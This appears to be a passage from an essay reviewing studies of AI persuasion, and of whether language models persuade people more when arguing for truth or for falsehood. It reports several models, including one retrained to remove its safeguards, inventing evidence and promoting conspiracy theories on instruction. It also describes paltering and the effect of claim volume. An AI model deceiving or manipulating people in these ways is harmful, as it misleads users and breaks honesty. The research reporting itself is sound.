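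Better writing can also help a campaign reach people by convincing editors to publish its articles. Darren Linvill, a co-author of the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI made the language of the Iranian articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, and that this would have been much harder for such an operation a few years earlier.

OpenAI can see what its users type, but its ratings depend on effects it has to infer from public evidence. It warned that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they did not cause. Its rating scale also measures a campaign's spread and the reactions it drew, not whether it changed anyone's beliefs. For example, the Polish politician may have held the same views about Bandera for years, and a government may deny a rumor that few people believe. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, a co-author of the 2023 report,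 accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but likewise regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

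## Experiments in which the same AI argues for truth and for falsehood

The propaganda experiments included no true articles to compare with the false ones. In three later studies, the same AI argued for both true and false claims, in live conversations instead of articles. These studies can be used to estimate how much more persuasive the AI is, if at all, when it argues for the truth.

### A paid quiz with honest and deceptive partners

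Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the Oiticica. Others asked for forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 would rise. A group of 180 took the quiz alone. The rest discussed each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, and a random draw decided whether the partner argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders had argued for.

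People chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that instead. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Most of the large gap between truth and falsehood would exist without any persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one about 30% of the time. Accuracy relative to the solo quiz is therefore a better measure of persuasion.

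| Partner | Share of answers correct | Change from solo quiz |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Human, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

(These figures don't match the earlier ones exactly, probably because nobody yet knew the answers to the forecasting questions.)

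On this measure the truth advantage disappears. Claude's lies lowered accuracy slightly more than its truthful arguments raised it, but with standard errors of 2.0 and 2.6 points, the difference could easily be chance. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting accuracy left less room for truthful persuasion to show an effect. Only 29.8% of the answers people gave on their own were wrong, so the 12.2-point gain when Claude argued for the truth was 41% of the largest gain possible. The 15.1-point loss when it argued for falsehood was only 22% of the largest loss possible, which makes truth almost twice as persuasive by this measure.

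But many of those correct answers came from people who were certain about the Amazon and whom nobody could have misled. On a two-option question, guessers are right about half the time. If 29.8% guessed wrongly, roughly another 29.8% guessed correctly, and the remaining 40.4% knew the answer. If Claude could sway only the guessers, it won over 41% of those who had guessed wrongly and 51% of those who had guessed correctly, so falsehood persuaded more often. The quiz therefore gives no clear evidence that either truth or falsehood has an advantage.

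One result does favor truth. Claude's success at persuading people of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each further question, while its success with right answers held steady. When people stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they also followed its later advice less often. Human persuaders showed no such decline.

### Conspiracy theories that people were unsure about

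Costello and colleagues recruited undecided people, which largely avoided the problem of beliefs having more room to move in one direction than the other. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had to rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 to take part. An AI fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so promoting a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

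The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards and permitted to invent evidence. A conversation of about five minutes raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval, from 1.0 points in favor of debunking to 4.0 in favor of promotion, rules out a large average advantage for either side. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. It raised belief by 11.9 points when promoting them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them.

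In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more and promotion moved only 7% that far, a difference the averages don't show. Promotion more often produced small changes, persuading people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller group to abandon theirs almost entirely. The scale may explain part of this difference. The average starting belief was 55, which left slightly less room to rise than to fall, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

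Participants liked the AI better when it was misleading them. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for debunking) and said it gave them more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI seemed friendlier when it promoted a theory because it was supporting something people already found partly credible.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the conversations promoting false claims, the researchers disclosed the deception and had a fresh copy of the AI rebut each claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Victims of a real campaign are unlikely to get a correction like this one, which came within minutes from an AI that had the full transcript.

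### An instruction to argue truthfully

In a third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6. The share of promoting claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the AI didn't argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI complied, promotion kept 64% of its earlier effect, or between 7 and 8 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in promotion's effect largely to the AI's failures to comply, but by these figures non-compliance accounts for about 3 points and weaker arguments for about 4.

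The remaining 7 or 8 points show that an AI can promote a false conclusion with mostly true statements, a tactic usually called paltering. An AI arguing that aircraft spray chemicals to control the population could accurately describe real cloud-seeding programs without mentioning that they are unrelated to the trails behind airliners. A fact-checker would find little to correct in the individual sentences of the most accurate quarter of conversations in which the AI promoted a false conclusion, yet these conversations still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three GPT-4o experiments.

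This is also the closest thing to a test of the 2023 report's conjecture that a truthful model might be more useful to a propagandist than one that often produces falsehoods. The truthful model was clearly worse, at least at promoting conspiracy theories.

### Four newer models

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used four of the most advanced models available at the time, all with their normal safeguards in place. The prompts again allowed the models to invent evidence.

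| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | Conversations in which it complied | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 21% | 3.6% |

When told to debunk conspiracy theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude and Grok were slightly better at promoting the theories than at debunking them, while Gemini was better at debunking. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it instead. Whether a model followed instructions to mislead people mattered far more than any built-in advantage of truth. More false claims did not bring more persuasion, since Claude's claims were false about half as often as Gemini's but it had a larger effect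 when promoting conspiracies.

In the same experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The effect was much smaller when the AI promoted the theory. Claude raised supportive posting by 8.8 points, Grok by 8.5 and Gemini by about 4, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

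Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Consistent with this, the gap appeared even among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the AI's side. The posts were imaginary, but the researchers cite earlier work in which stated intentions to share predicted real sharing reasonably well.

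### Confidence and the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues found that truth does have an advantage with some people. Their participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They got about half right, so neither side had the head start that truth had in the paid quiz. They rated their confidence in each answer and then discussed five of the questions with an advisor. The AI advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

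In the first experiment, the AI persuaded people 76% of the time when arguing for the truth and 82% when arguing for a falsehood, not a significant difference. Neither had an advantage in the second experiment. But both experiments measured persuasion in a conversation about a question on which the participant was especially unsure. Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record of good or bad advice could not distort the comparison. In these, the AI succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood.

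The size of the gap depended heavily on how confident people had been beforehand. These are the success rates that the researchers' statistical model predicts:

| Participant's confidence in their own answer | AI argues for the truth | AI argues for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | about 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | about 17 points |

Confidence made people who were right much harder to mislead, but it made people who were wrong only a little harder to correct. Those who are confidently right probably know something about the subject, which helps them spot a bad argument.

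This pattern may explain why Costello and colleagues found no average advantage. They included only undecided people, and Jones and colleagues would expect almost no advantage in that group. The comparison is only approximate, because belief in a conspiracy theory isn't the same as confidence in a physics answer.

Confidence offers limited protection in practice. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about things they don't know.

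Truth's advantage seems to depend on hearing an argument. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a hint that named an answer as correct. When participants got no feedback on their answers, true hints persuaded them 25% of the time and false hints 32%, while full conversations persuaded them 81% of the time when the AI argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. The difference can't arise just because true answers sound more plausible, since true hints would then have been more persuasive too.

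The AI's advantage when arguing for the truth may be partly due to its giving up on some of the falsehoods. Across the experiments, it conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended the truth. Nearly half of the concessions concerned a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The AI had to argue that the starter would reach half of its day-10 size on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. Excluding the conversations in which the AI conceded left the pooled advantage just short of statistical significance, although it strengthened the effect of confidence. GPT-5 never conceded, but by then the researchers had also dropped some of the positions that were hardest to defend.

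The fourth experiment added human advisors. They succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, a gap of 32 points. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap of 15. The difference between the two gaps was not significant (*p* = 0.27), so the experiment does not establish that AI depends less on the truth than people do. The human gap came mostly from people who had to argue against their own original answer. They succeeded 74% of the time for truth and 26% for falsehood, compared with 56% and 43% for people defending an answer they had chosen themselves. The gap may arise because people are bad at defending what they think is false.

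Jones and colleagues also cast doubt on whether people learn to distrust a deceptive AI. In their second experiment, participants received no feedback on their answers. An AI that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row still persuaded them 89% of the time on the fifth question, compared with 90% for one that had been right every time. In the paid quiz, participants did grow more resistant to Claude's lies, perhaps because it included easier questions on which they could catch Claude lying.

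### The number of claims, true or false

Truth's advantage may be small and unreliable because people respond to the number of factual claims they hear and can't check them during a conversation. Much of the evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

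Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have increased persuasion. After Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones had any additional effect. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

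A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested AI against skilled human persuaders, including champion debaters, on British policy questions. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When the researchers forced the AI to write at human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the best debaters disappeared. The limit also made its messages shorter and slower, so this doesn't prove that making fewer claims caused the AI to lose its lead.

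Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners whose partners made a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more inclined to think their partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05).

These two studies concern the truth of individual statements, since a policy position is not itself true or false. The truthfulness experiment by Costello and colleagues suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion when the conclusion is false. When the AI was instructed to be truthful, conversations contained 12.0 substantive checkable claims on average, compared with 12.6 before, yet promoting conspiracy theories lost about a third of its effect even when the AI complied. Those averages include the debunking conversations, so the number of claims supporting the conspiracy theories may have fallen further. The true facts available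 to support a false theory may also be less convincing than invented ones.
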